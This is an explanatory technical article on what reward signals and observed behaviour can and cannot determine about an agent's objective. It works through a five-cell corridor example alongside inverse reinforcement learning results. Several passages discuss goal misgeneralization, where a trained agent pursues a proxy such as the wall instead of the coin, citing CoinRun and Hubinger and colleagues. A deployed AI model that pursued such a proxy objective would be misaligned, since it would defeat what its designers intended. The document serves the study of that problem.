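# What training on rewards can determine about an agent's objective, compared with inferring it from behaviour

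## Two sources of information about an objective

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the result with a number called a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that actions with high scores become more likely. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent act and tries to work out which rewards would explain its behaviour. Roboticists use the inverse method to train machines on tasks such as driving or aerobatic helicopter flight from the behaviour of human experts, who often find it hard to write down what they are aiming for. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives an example from outside engineering, in which an experimental psychologist wants to know what motivates a mouse and can only watch how it behaves.

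Both problems concern a rule that assigns numbers to what happens. The observer has to guess the rule from behaviour, and many rules usually fit. The reinforcement learner receives the numbers themselves, as rewards, but this can still leave its objective uncertain, because "the learner's objective" can mean either the rule that produced the rewards or whatever the finished system turns out to pursue. Someone may know one of these without knowing the other.

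### States, actions and return

The usual model for both problems is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probabilities that depend only on s and a. This move is called a transition, and the probabilities are the environment's dynamics. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes, or with what probability, in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each action taken in a state. Amin and Singh reward arrival in a state, while Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, let the number depend on the whole transition. Amin and Singh also use "environment" to mean everything except the reward function, which is useful because one environment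 can then have many reward functions.

An agent that acts for many steps collects many rewards. To compare one course of action with another, researchers add the rewards into a single number, the return, in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, and the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal if it has the highest expected return.

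An agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right. It can step left or right, and a step into a wall leaves it where it was. It starts in cell 1, and a coin lies in cell 5, against the right-hand wall. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run from start to finish). Every other step gives 0. With a discount of 0.9, walking straight to the coin gives rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. An agent that first bumps into the left-hand wall once gets its reward one step later, so its return drops to 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. An agent that moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever gets a return of 0. The only optimal policy is to step right in every cell.

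That is the training level. In the test level, the agent starts in cell 3, the coin is in cell 1, and entering cell 1 or cell 5 ends the episode. A single reward function can cover both levels only if each state records the positions of both the agent and the coin. One such function, "reach the coin", gives a reward of 1 for entering the cell that holds the coin. Another, "reach the right-hand wall", gives a reward of 1 for entering cell 5, whether or not the coin is there.

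| Level and behaviour | Return under "reach the coin" | Return under "reach the right-hand wall" |
|---|---|---|
| Training: four steps right | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Test: two steps left | 0.9 | 0 |
| Test: two steps right | 0 | 0.9 |

If the designer trains on the coin, "reach the right-hand wall" is a proxy objective, meaning that pursuing it leads to the same behaviour as pursuing the coin in training, but not elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) divides levels into two kinds. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so training there gives no signal against the proxy. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns less reward under the true goal than the best policy would. The training corridor is non-distinguishing,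 while the test corridor is distinguishing, with a reward shortfall of 0.9.

The corridor is a simplified version of the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar toy case, a maze in which every door happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward.

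### Opposite problems

Reinforcement learning derives a policy from rewards. In the corridor, it starts with the reward for cell 5 and, if training succeeds, produces the policy "always step right". Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from that policy to a reward that would explain it. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998 as finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, its sensory inputs and a model of its physical surroundings. Two years later, Ng and Russell presented three methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Two of them assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy, and the third uses a finite set of observed runs. In all three cases they found what they called degeneracy, a large set of reward functions that all make the observed policy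 optimal.

To infer a reward function from a policy, the observer must assume something about how the agent turns its reward function into actions. This procedure, rational or not, is the agent's planner. The simplest assumption is a perfect planner, which always picks an optimal action. A common looser assumption, which Skalse and colleagues also analyse, is the Boltzmann-rational planner, under which the probability of an action falls exponentially with the return it would forfeit. In cell 4 of the training level, stepping right is worth 1 and stepping left is worth 0.81, because the agent would have to walk back. A Boltzmann-rational agent with its rationality parameter set to 10 steps right about 87% of the time. An observer who sees a step left may therefore have seen either a mistake or an agent with a different objective, and which interpretation the observer chooses depends on the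 assumed planner. For human subjects, every such assumption is doubtful. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the true relation between preferences and behaviour as practically impossible to capture in a simple model, and works out how far a demonstrator can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward goes wrong.

### What the observer, the learner and the designer have

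The observer knows the agent's behaviour and the environment's dynamics, but sees no rewards. In the training corridor, the agent moves right in each of cells 1 to 4, which gives the observer four pairs of state and action. From the dynamics, the observer also knows that the agent could have stepped left in each cell, and where that step would have led. Amin and Singh distinguish an observer who sees the full policy from one who sees only trajectories, which are particular runs and show the policy only in the states they pass through. In the training level, both observers get the same information, because one run passes through all four cells where the agent has a choice. Neither observer has seen any state in which the coin lies in cell 1.

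The learner has a record of its own transitions and their rewards. Each entry has four parts: state, action, reward, next state. One entry might be "cell 3, left, 0, cell 2" and another "cell 4, right, 1, end of episode". The record includes any mistakes the learner made. The learner usually starts without a model of the dynamics, which the observer was given, and must learn what it needs from the same transitions. It is never given the reward function itself, only the function's values at the transitions it made. The 1 it receives on entering cell 5 doesn't show whether the reward was for reaching the coin or the wall. The training algorithm uses these rewards to change the learner's parameters, but the learner may still end up with no representation of reward.

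The designer knows the training reward, which is the reward function actually used to train the learner. In the corridor example, the designer wrote this function and so knows that collecting the coin gives reward. The designer can also watch the trained agent in both the training and test levels, and may be able to inspect its parameters. None of this directly shows the agent's objective. The designer therefore has to infer it, as any other observer would, but with the advantages of knowing how the agent was trained and being able to choose the situations in which to watch it.

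### The reward behind the data and the objective of the trained agent

For any of these records, one can ask which reward function generated it. The observer is asking which reward function the watched agent was optimising, while someone who reads the learner's record is asking which rule produced the rewards. The designer of the corridor wrote that rule, so does not need to ask.

Even a complete account of where the rewards came from is not enough to determine which objective the trained agent ends up with. As Hubinger and colleagues note, once training is over, the agent's actions depend on the parameters that training left behind, and no longer on the objective that the training process used. Two trained agents might both step right in every cell of the training level, yet in the test level one turns left for the coin and the other walks right to the wall. The same training reward, and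 even the same record of transitions, could have produced both agents.

Their behavioural objectives do distinguish them. An agent's behavioural objective is the reward function it appears to pursue after training, judged by what it does, including in new situations. The distinction between this and the training objective has had several names. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike and colleagues described a reward-result gap, the difference between the reward supplied to the agent and the reward that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its policy. Some of the causes they give are mundane, such as sparse rewards, training that stalls early and too little exploration. Hubinger and colleagues contrast the behavioural objective with the base objective, and Langosco and colleagues contrast it with the intended objective. "Intended" can mislead,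 because a designer may also write a reward function that fails to express what they want. That problem does not arise in the corridor, where the designer wants the agent to get the coin and rewards it for doing so.

Defining the behavioural objective as the output of "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning is less exact than it sounds. It leaves open which planner to assume and how to break ties between reward functions that fit equally well. It also applies to too much. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, even a bottle cap optimises something, if one allows the reward function that pays 1 for doing whatever a bottle cap does. Langosco and colleagues deal with this by comparing two explanations of a run. On the agent explanation, the run comes from something that pursues one of many possible reward functions. On the device explanation, it comes from a fixed policy with no objective behind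 it. Each explanation starts from a prior, a weighting of the candidates before any evidence, and gives the run some probability. Talk of an objective is warranted if the agent explanation gives the higher probability on average. The weight of each reward function R, given a run τ, is then

p(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) × p(R).

In the test corridor, the agent's two steps right shift probability from the coin to the wall as its objective. The size of the shift depends on the prior and the assumed planner, so an objective inferred from behaviour always depends partly on the observer's assumptions. It is also not a claim about what happens inside the agent, which may or may not contain anything like a stored goal.

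### When data identify an objective

Skalse and colleagues treat every source of data as a function of the reward. Feed in a reward function and out comes the data that it would produce: a policy, in the observer's case, or a list of values at the visited transitions, in the learner's. Two reward functions that produce the same data are ones that no quantity of such data can separate. Whether this does any harm depends on the use. If f(R) stands for the data and g(R) for the thing one wants to compute from the reward function, the data suffice when

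f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Confusing the coin with the wall does not affect the answer if g is the optimal policy in the training corridor alone, but it makes the answer wrong if g is the optimal policy in both levels.

Under a stricter standard, data identify the reward function that generated them if all the reward functions consistent with the data make the same behaviour optimal in every environment. Amin and Singh define identification in much this way. They accept representational ambiguity, which remains between reward functions that make the same behaviour optimal in every environment, but not experimental ambiguity, which observing the agent in more environments could reduce. They also make an exception for an agent whose true reward is constant, since such an agent may do anything.

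For the trained agent, the evidence is instead whatever the designer knows about the agent, including how it behaved in training and in any tests, and perhaps something about its parameters. The candidates are the objectives it might be pursuing. This evidence identifies the behavioural objective when the same behaviour is best under every candidate that fits the evidence, in new situations as well as old ones. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, formalise this for the case where the only evidence is training behaviour. They divide the states into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. The training-compatible goal set then contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action is best in each visited state.

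Krakovna and Kramar describe these as the goals consistent with the training rewards, but their definition refers to the agent's actions, not the reward numbers, and the difference matters in the corridor. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand wall" belong to the set. So does a reward function that gives −1 for every step until the episode ends, because stepping right in every cell also ends the episode soonest. Under that function, the four rewards on the way to cell 5 would have been −1 each. The learner's record has 0, 0, 0 and 1, so that function cannot have generated the data. The trained agent might nonetheless act as if its goal were to end the episode quickly. In the test level, where both ends of the corridor are two steps away, it would then have no reason to prefer the coin.

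The main question is how much the reward numbers add in each case. Which of the observer's uncertainties disappear once a learner receives them, and which return as uncertainty about what the trained agent will do in situations its training did not sample?

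## What behaviour alone leaves undetermined

Inverse reinforcement learning is easiest when the observer has seen the agent's whole policy, knows the environment's dynamics and can assume the agent never makes a mistake. For this case, Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions fit the policy, and Amin and Singh restate their result compactly.

### Which reward functions explain a policy

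Suppose the environment has d states. Let R be a column of d numbers, giving the reward for arriving in each state. For each action a, let P_a be a table with d rows and d columns, whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that action a takes the agent from s to s′. P_π is the same sort of table for the policy π: its row for state s is the row of P_a for whichever action the policy takes there. I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount. Then π is optimal for R exactly when, for every action a,

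(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0,

where the inequality has to hold in each of the d rows.

The inverse matrix equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so multiplying it by R gives, for each state, the reward for arriving there plus the discounted rewards the agent collects afterwards by following π. Call this column W. P_aW lists what the agent can expect, from each state, if it takes action a once and then follows π. P_πW lists what it can expect if it follows π from the start. So the condition is that no single departure from π, in any state, increases the expected discounted reward. Checking single departures is enough, because if a longer departure would improve on π, some single departure would too.

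In cell 4 of the training corridor, the condition compares arriving in cell 5 with arriving in cell 3. Write r₃, r₄ and r₅ for the rewards for arriving in those cells. A step right earns r₅ and ends the episode. A step left earns r₃, followed by r₄ and r₅ on the way back. "Always step right" is therefore optimal only if

r₅ ≥ r₃ + 0.9r₄ + 0.81r₅.

A reward of 1 in cell 5 and nothing elsewhere passes, since 1 is more than 0.81. Adding a reward of 0.2 in cell 4 also passes, since 1 is more than 0.99. Adding 0.3 instead fails, since 1 is less than 1.08, and an agent that valued cell 4 that much would turn back to visit it again. So an observer who sees the agent walk straight to the end can rule out some rewards.

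Each of these inequalities is linear in the rewards, so the reward functions that satisfy it lie on one side of a flat boundary in d-dimensional space. Amin and Singh also require every reward to lie between a fixed minimum and maximum, which keeps the region from extending to infinity. The reward functions that meet all these constraints form a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. Because this region is convex, any weighted average of two reward functions that explain the policy also explains it. The region always contains the zero reward function, since every inequality then becomes 0 ≥ 0 and every policy is optimal.

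Four reward functions that all make "always step right" optimal in the training corridor show how different the candidates can be:

| Reward function | Return from stepping right in cell 4 | Return from stepping left, then walking back | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the coin | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 10 for the coin | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| −1 for every step | −1 | −2.71 | 1.71 |
| 0 everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

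### Two kinds of ambiguity

Amin and Singh prove that two reward functions make the same behaviour optimal in every environment exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Giving a coin a reward of 10 instead of 1 only changes the units, like counting in cents instead of dollars. To remove the choice of units, they subtract the smallest reward and divide by the range, which turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Representational ambiguity is this freedom to rescale, plus the fact that a constant reward fits any behaviour.

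Experimental ambiguity arises when different reward functions fit the behaviour seen so far and still differ after this conversion. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square y a little and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Moving the walls can settle the question. In one rearranged maze the agent's route shows that y is rewarding, and in another the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. Each new maze adds inequalities that the reward function must satisfy, although the zero reward always satisfies them. In principle, an observer who can choose the environments freely can remove all experimental ambiguity.

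In the corridor, the coin reward and the penalty per step are experimentally ambiguous. The test level might not separate them, because both ends are equally far away. A better test starts the agent in cell 4 with the coin in cell 1. The coin is then three steps to the left and the bare wall one step to the right, so an agent that seeks the coin goes left and an agent that minimises steps goes right.

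A reward of −1 on every step can favour some policies over others, even though it is constant, if the agent can end the episode. Amin and Singh's proof that constants are harmless relies on every row of P_a summing to 1, which means the agent always arrives in some state and collects the constant again. A constant c then adds c + γc + γ²c + …, or c/(1 − γ), to the return of every policy. In the corridor, taking the coin ends the episode, so the agent stops collecting the constant. If the designer adds a bonus of c to every step, an agent in cell 4 can take 1 + c now, or wander forever and collect c each time, which is worth 10c. When c is above 1/9, wandering is worth more, so the agent never takes the coin.

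The result still holds if we treat "episode over" as another state, which the agent never leaves, and add the constant there too. But most work on episodes that end fixes the reward in such terminal states at zero, as Skalse and colleagues do. With that convention, adding a constant per step is safe only if the agent cannot end the episode.

### What an agent's mistakes reveal

A perfect planner's behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much. Behaviour reveals more when the agent errs more often at lower stakes. In cell 4, the Boltzmann-rational agent with a rationality parameter of 10 steps right about 87% of the time for a coin worth 1. If the coin is worth 10, it steps left only about six times in a billion, and if the reward is zero everywhere, it steps left half the time. An observer can therefore tell these three rewards apart, but only if they know the parameter, because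 a coin worth 10 and a parameter of 1 also produce 87%.

Even with the parameter known, some reward functions remain inseparable. Skalse and colleagues prove that the policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent determines its reward function up to two kinds of change. One is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with zero for terminal states, and replace the reward for each transition by

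R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. This changes the returns of all courses of action from that state by the same amount, so their ranking and the margins between them stay the same.

If Φ is 10/9 in each of cells 1 to 4 of the training corridor, the reward for an ordinary step changes from 0 to 0.9 × 10/9 − 10/9, which is −1/9. The reward for the step onto the coin changes from 1 to 1 − 10/9, which is also −1/9. Potential shaping has turned a reward of 1 for the coin into a penalty of 1/9 for every step. The agent will make the same mistakes equally often under either reward function, so no amount of data from this level can show whether its objective is to get the coin or to finish.

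The other change is possible when the reward depends on which state a step leads to. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, behaviour depends only on the average of the two rewards, so one can rise and the other fall by the same amount without changing behaviour. Rewards for transitions that cannot happen can take any value. Skalse and colleagues consider a new environment in which the transition probabilities for some state and action have changed. They show that, for any expected reward one chooses for that state and action, some reward function produces it and still fits the old behaviour perfectly. Suppose the corridor floor becomes slippery, so that a step right from cell 4 sometimes leaves the agent where it was. That transition never occurred before, so the old behaviour gives no information about its reward. The result does not hold if rewards depend only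 on the current state and action.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reach a similar result for an agent that receives a bonus for acting randomly. The bonus is a weight λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how spread out they are. Such an agent takes every action with some probability. For any policy π of this kind, and any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward function makes π optimal and v(s) the agent's prospects from state s:

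f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where T(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ and the sum runs over all next states. The observer learns π and has to guess v. A count of unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions there are n × k rewards to find, but the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. In the corridor that means eight rewards, four observed probabilities and four numbers left to guess. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions. For a fixed starting distribution and fixed dynamics, the observer can find the reward only up to potential shaping and changes in places that the optimal agent has no chance of visiting.

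Cao and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that every choice reflects both the agent's immediate reward and the rewards it expects later. An observer can separate the two by watching the agent under two different discount factors, because the discount factor changes only how much future rewards count. Watching the agent under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can also separate them. In either case, the observer recovers the reward up to a constant, provided that the two settings meet a technical condition that rules out coincidences.

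The Boltzmann-rational agent in the corridor is a simple example of this. With a discount of 0.9 and a rationality parameter of 10, the agent in cell 4 steps right 87% of the time under either a coin reward of 1 or a cost of 1/9 per step. If the discount drops to 0.5, the margin in cell 4 becomes 0.75 under the coin reward and about 0.08 under the step cost. The agent then steps right more than 99.9% of the time under the coin reward and about 70% under the step cost.

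### When the planner is unknown too

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions, but nobody knows this for people. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat this as a third ambiguity, worse than the two that Amin and Singh identify. They write the planner, which turns rewards into actions, as a function p, so that a pair (p, R) explains the policy π if p(R) = π. The observer sees only π and has to recover both p and R.

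Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that outputs the policy whatever reward function it receives. Seeing the agent in more environments does not narrow down the reward function, because the policy can cover all of them and the same construction still works. They compare this with Hume's point that no description of what is the case settles what ought to be. The probability of seeing a policy given a reward function is an average over planners, so it is undefined until the observer decides how likely each planner is.

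They single out three pairs that explain any policy while offering no insight into it. For the policy "always step right", these are:

- a planner that steps right regardless of the reward, paired with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for stepping right and 0 for anything else;
- an anti-greedy planner, which always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, paired with a reward of −1 for stepping right and 0 for anything else.

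Any sensible explanation of the behaviour has an opposite that fits equally well. If the behaviour fits a competent agent that wants the coin, it also fits an agent that hates the coin but always chooses the worst available action by its own standards. Both explanations predict the same steps in the same cells, but someone trying to help the agent would give it the coin under the first and hide the coin under the second.

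To bound the harm a wrong choice could do, Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which proved it for an agent whose observed rewards may be corrupted in any way. The bound is on regret, which is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy would have earned.

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a reward function R has a mirror image, 1 − R, with rewards in the same range. Over t steps, a policy that earns G under R earns t − G under 1 − R. If M and m are the most and the least that any policy can earn under R, the policy's regret is M − G under R and G − m under 1 − R. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. The greatest possible regret is the largest value of M − m across all environments and reward functions. If the evidence cannot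 distinguish R from 1 − R in the case where M − m reaches that value, no policy can bring its worst-case regret below half of it.

The result depends on a very strong premise. Everitt and colleagues remark that the result is unsurprising, because a class that contains every possible corruption leaves no connection between the observed reward and the true one. Applied to behaviour, the premise is that an observer thinks a person may be pursuing their goals or systematically defeating them, and has no view about which. The bound also covers only the worst case. If the observer has any reason to think the person is more likely to be pursuing their goals than defeating them, the expected regret can be much lower.

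### Whether simplicity can pick the right pair

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of their paper examining whether this preference would work here. They measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object.

Suppose the simplest pair of planner and reward function that explains a person's policy takes a program of 1,000 bits. A few more bits are enough to apply the planner to the reward function, which yields the policy, then turn that policy into a planner that follows it whatever the reward, and attach a reward of zero. The first degenerate pair therefore needs at most a few bits more than 1,000, as do the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. All three are close to the minimum length, whatever the true explanation is. The mirror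 image of any pair adds only two minus signs, so simplicity barely distinguishes a person's reward function from its exact opposite.

How short a program is depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the single symbol 0 could stand for the sensible pair, while every other pair could take millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and restrict their result to languages in which the basic operations (applying a planner to a reward function, negating both, building a planner from a policy) add at most a small constant to a program's length. Ordinary languages generally meet this condition, since each operation takes a few lines. But there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and designing one to express human goals briefly would require an assumption about what those goals are.

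A more serious gap in the argument is that a degenerate pair can be close to the minimum complexity without being simpler than the true pair. The shortest way to write down a person's policy may be to write down what they want and how they plan, errors included, and then combine the two. In that case the true pair is the shortest of all, and the degenerate pairs are slightly longer because they contain the policy. To exclude this, Armstrong and Mindermann need the true pair to be well above the minimum, which they conjecture and support with informal arguments.

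The best argument offered for the conjecture is that a sensible pair of goals and planning must contain information that the policy lacks. In experiments on anchoring, people offered more or less for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete policy already includes these offers. A sensible pair must also classify them as mistakes and specify how large each mistake is, without counting a higher offer for something the person really likes as a mistake. Human judgements about such cases vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of the questions, which suggests that the policy does not settle them. People have also failed for centuries to find a simple rule for separating aims from errors, though the difficulty of finding a short program is weak evidence that none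 exists. The conjecture remains open, since the shortest description of a human being might happen to divide into goals and planning, which is a question about brains.

This objection is weaker against the mirror image. If the true pair is the simplest, its mirror image is only a few bits longer. A prior that halves the weight of a hypothesis for each extra bit would then favour the true pair by a fixed factor, perhaps ten or a thousand. Both pairs predict the same behaviour everywhere, so no observation could change that factor, which would depend entirely on how many symbols the language needs for a minus sign.

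Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting running time as well as length, but this leaves the first degenerate pair as simple as before. Penalising only complicated reward functions favours the pair whose reward is zero, and penalising only complicated planners favours the pair with the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but would allow others that treat some states in one degenerate way and the rest in another.

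### Assumptions that narrow the candidates

People often guess each other's wishes correctly and agree about who is behaving irrationally. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions they did not derive from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions because the assumptions concern what counts as a plausible goal or a reasonable way of pursuing it. Their theorem does not establish how many such assumptions an observer needs. A few weak ones and a lot of data might be enough.

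One candidate is an assumption about the agent's internal workings. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confident manner that he holds the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and the call fits both. Someone who could read her decision procedure would see whether it estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. But they would have to assume that the part labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability. This is a large assumption for a human brain, whose parts have no labels.

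Researchers more commonly replace the perfect planner with a model of particular human biases. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reviews several attempts. Evans and colleagues (2016) modelled people who discount hyperbolically, giving extra weight to immediate rewards in ways they may later regret. With such a model, an observer who sees someone buy cigarettes every evening need not conclude that, all things considered, the person wants to smoke. Singh and colleagues (2018) allowed for different attitudes to risk. Chan and colleagues (2021) tried many models from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong model can produce large errors in the inferred reward, but that a less wrong one produces smaller errors. This suggests that an observer can make progress without a perfect theory of human planning.

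Other results in the same review are less favourable. Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that a mistake about which options the agent had can be catastrophic for the inference. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data instead of specifying it, and met serious practical difficulties. Each bias model also needs some basis. If psychologists establish it by asking people what they really wanted, they rely on the normative assumption that people's considered answers are a better guide than their actions. Most people would grant that assumption, but it does not come from the behaviour itself.

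### Acting on a reward that remains uncertain

An observer may have to act before the ambiguity is gone. Most existing algorithms pick one reward function from the feasible set, meaning all those that fit the data, and then proceed as though it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that nothing recommends that choice over the others, and that the user gets no warning of how wrong it could be. They propose to choose the decision x whose worst outcome is least bad:

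minimise over x the maximum, over all R in the feasible set, of L(R, x),

where L(R, x) is the loss from decision x if R is the true reward function. The loss that remains in the worst case is their measure of how uninformative the data are for the decision in hand. Skalse and colleagues' criterion settles only whether the data suffice, while this measure also gives the most that the ambiguity could cost.

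In a small simulation, a person on a three-lane road places values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 on passing a ball, a square and a triangle. An observer tries to estimate how strongly this person prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. After a total of six demonstrations and comparisons, the reward functions that still fit the evidence imply answers anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Lazzati and Metelli choose the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary candidate could be wrong by 1.64. But the range includes both negative and positive values, so the observer still can't be sure which direction the person prefers.

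The corridor shows a similar limit. Suppose a helper must steer the agent in the test level, knowing only that the agent's goal is either the coin or the right-hand wall. Going left loses 0.9 if the goal is the wall, and going right loses 0.9 if it is the coin. The lowest expected loss the helper can guarantee is 0.45, by choosing left or right with equal probability. This is half the largest possible loss, as in the bound from Everitt and colleagues.

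Planning for the worst case can be too cautious when the worst candidate is far-fetched. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, therefore consider another way to carry an expert's behaviour over to new environments. They select the "average" of the policies induced by the rewards in a bounded part of the feasible set. Planning with a single reward function, the centroid or average of that part, produces this policy, and they derive an explicit formula for the centroid. The average of "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand wall" gives a reward of 0.5 at either end of the test corridor, so it gives the helper no reason to prefer one direction. Adding more candidates that favour the coin would make the average favour it too, so the choice of candidates acts much like a prior.

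Both methods require the observer to assume something about the planner, because without an assumption there is no feasible set of reward functions to work with. The algorithm in the robustness paper accepts imperfect demonstrators, but the user has to set an upper bound on the return each one loses through mistakes. If the user sets that bound to the largest possible loss, the demonstrations no longer rule out any reward function.

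## Which ambiguities observed rewards remove

A learner that records its own rewards doesn't need the observer's assumptions about planning, at least for the transitions it has recorded. The training corridor has four cells where the agent can act, with two actions in each, so there are eight state-action pairs. A learner that tries all eight receives a reward of 1 for stepping right from cell 4 and 0 for the other seven. Each of the observer's ambiguities involves a rival reward function that fits the same behaviour, but every rival below conflicts with at least one of these eight rewards.

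| Ambiguity | Rival to "1 for the coin" | Step that rules it out | Reward under the rival | Reward in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | 0 everywhere | Right from cell 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Scale | 10 for the coin | Right from cell 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Constant shift | An extra 0.05 for every step | Left from cell 3 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Sparse or per-step reward | −1/9 for every step | Left from cell 3 | −1/9 | 0 |
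| Planner or reward | −1 for the coin, with a planner that always picks the worst action | Right from cell 4 | −1 | 1 |

The learner observes these values directly, so it makes no difference how rational it is. Even if it chose every step at random, stepping right from cell 4 would still earn 1. The policy affects which transitions are recorded, and how soon, but not their rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem states that for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. It does not apply here because nobody is inferring the reward function from behaviour, but it applies again to anyone who later wants to know what the trained agent is pursuing.

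A learner can take a while to rule out the possibility that the reward is zero everywhere. If it starts in cell 1 and steps at random, it needs 20 steps on average to reach the coin, and it sees only zero rewards until then.

### When rewards cover whole episodes

Some learners receive one number for a whole episode instead of one for each step. Skalse and colleagues prove that the returns of complete runs determine the reward function except for the rewards of transitions that no run can reach and any potential shaping in which Φ is zero at the start. Suppose Φ is 0.5 in cell 4 and 0 everywhere else. Stepping from cell 3 to cell 4 now earns 0.45, taking the coin earns 0.5, and turning back from cell 4 earns −0.5. The straight walk still returns 0.729, and the returns of all other routes are also unchanged.

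Comparisons between complete runs reveal less. Suppose a person compares the straight walk with a walk that first bumps into the wall, and is more likely to pick the better one when the returns are further apart. Under the coin reward, the returns are 0.729 and 0.656. Under a cost of 1/9 per step, they are −0.382 and −0.455. The gap is 0.073 either way, so the person's choices can't distinguish the two reward functions. If the person never makes a mistake, the comparisons don't determine the reward's scale either.

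These losses do little harm, since neither potential shaping nor rescaling changes which policies are optimal, whatever the environment's dynamics. Ambiguity about the rewards of transitions outside the data is more serious, because those rewards remain undetermined even when the learner sees a reward for every step in the data.

### From sampled to unsampled transitions

"Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand wall" both give the eight numbers in the training record. The test level, with the coin in cell 1, adds six pairs of state and action, two in each of cells 2, 3 and 4. The two reward functions give the same reward for all but two of these pairs, which are stepping left from cell 2, onto the coin, and stepping right from cell 4, to the bare wall. Trying either step once would distinguish the two functions, but the learner can't do so during training.

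The coin and the wall are also only two candidates among many. Any six numbers could fill the six gaps without contradicting the record. The general argument is this:

1. Each recorded reward gives the value of the reward function at one sampled transition.
2. Many reward functions share all those values and differ at transitions outside the sample.
3. Some of these functions make different behaviour optimal in situations outside the sample.
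4. Only further samples, or an assumption about which reward functions are plausible, can favour one of them over the others.

It follows that the record does not identify the reward function in the strict sense.

Premise 2 holds by arithmetic unless someone restricts the candidates. Suppose the designer assumes that the reward is always a for touching the coin plus b for touching the right-hand wall. The training level then gives one equation, a + b = 1. One step left from cell 2 in the test level gives a, which determines b and therefore every reward in both levels. Without the assumption, the same step fills only one of the six gaps. Assumptions can therefore replace samples, but a wrong assumption fills the gaps with wrong values.

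Whether premise 3 holds depends on which situations the agent will face. If the only new one is a longer corridor with the coin still at the right-hand end, reaching the coin and reaching the wall take the same steps, so the ambiguity does not matter.

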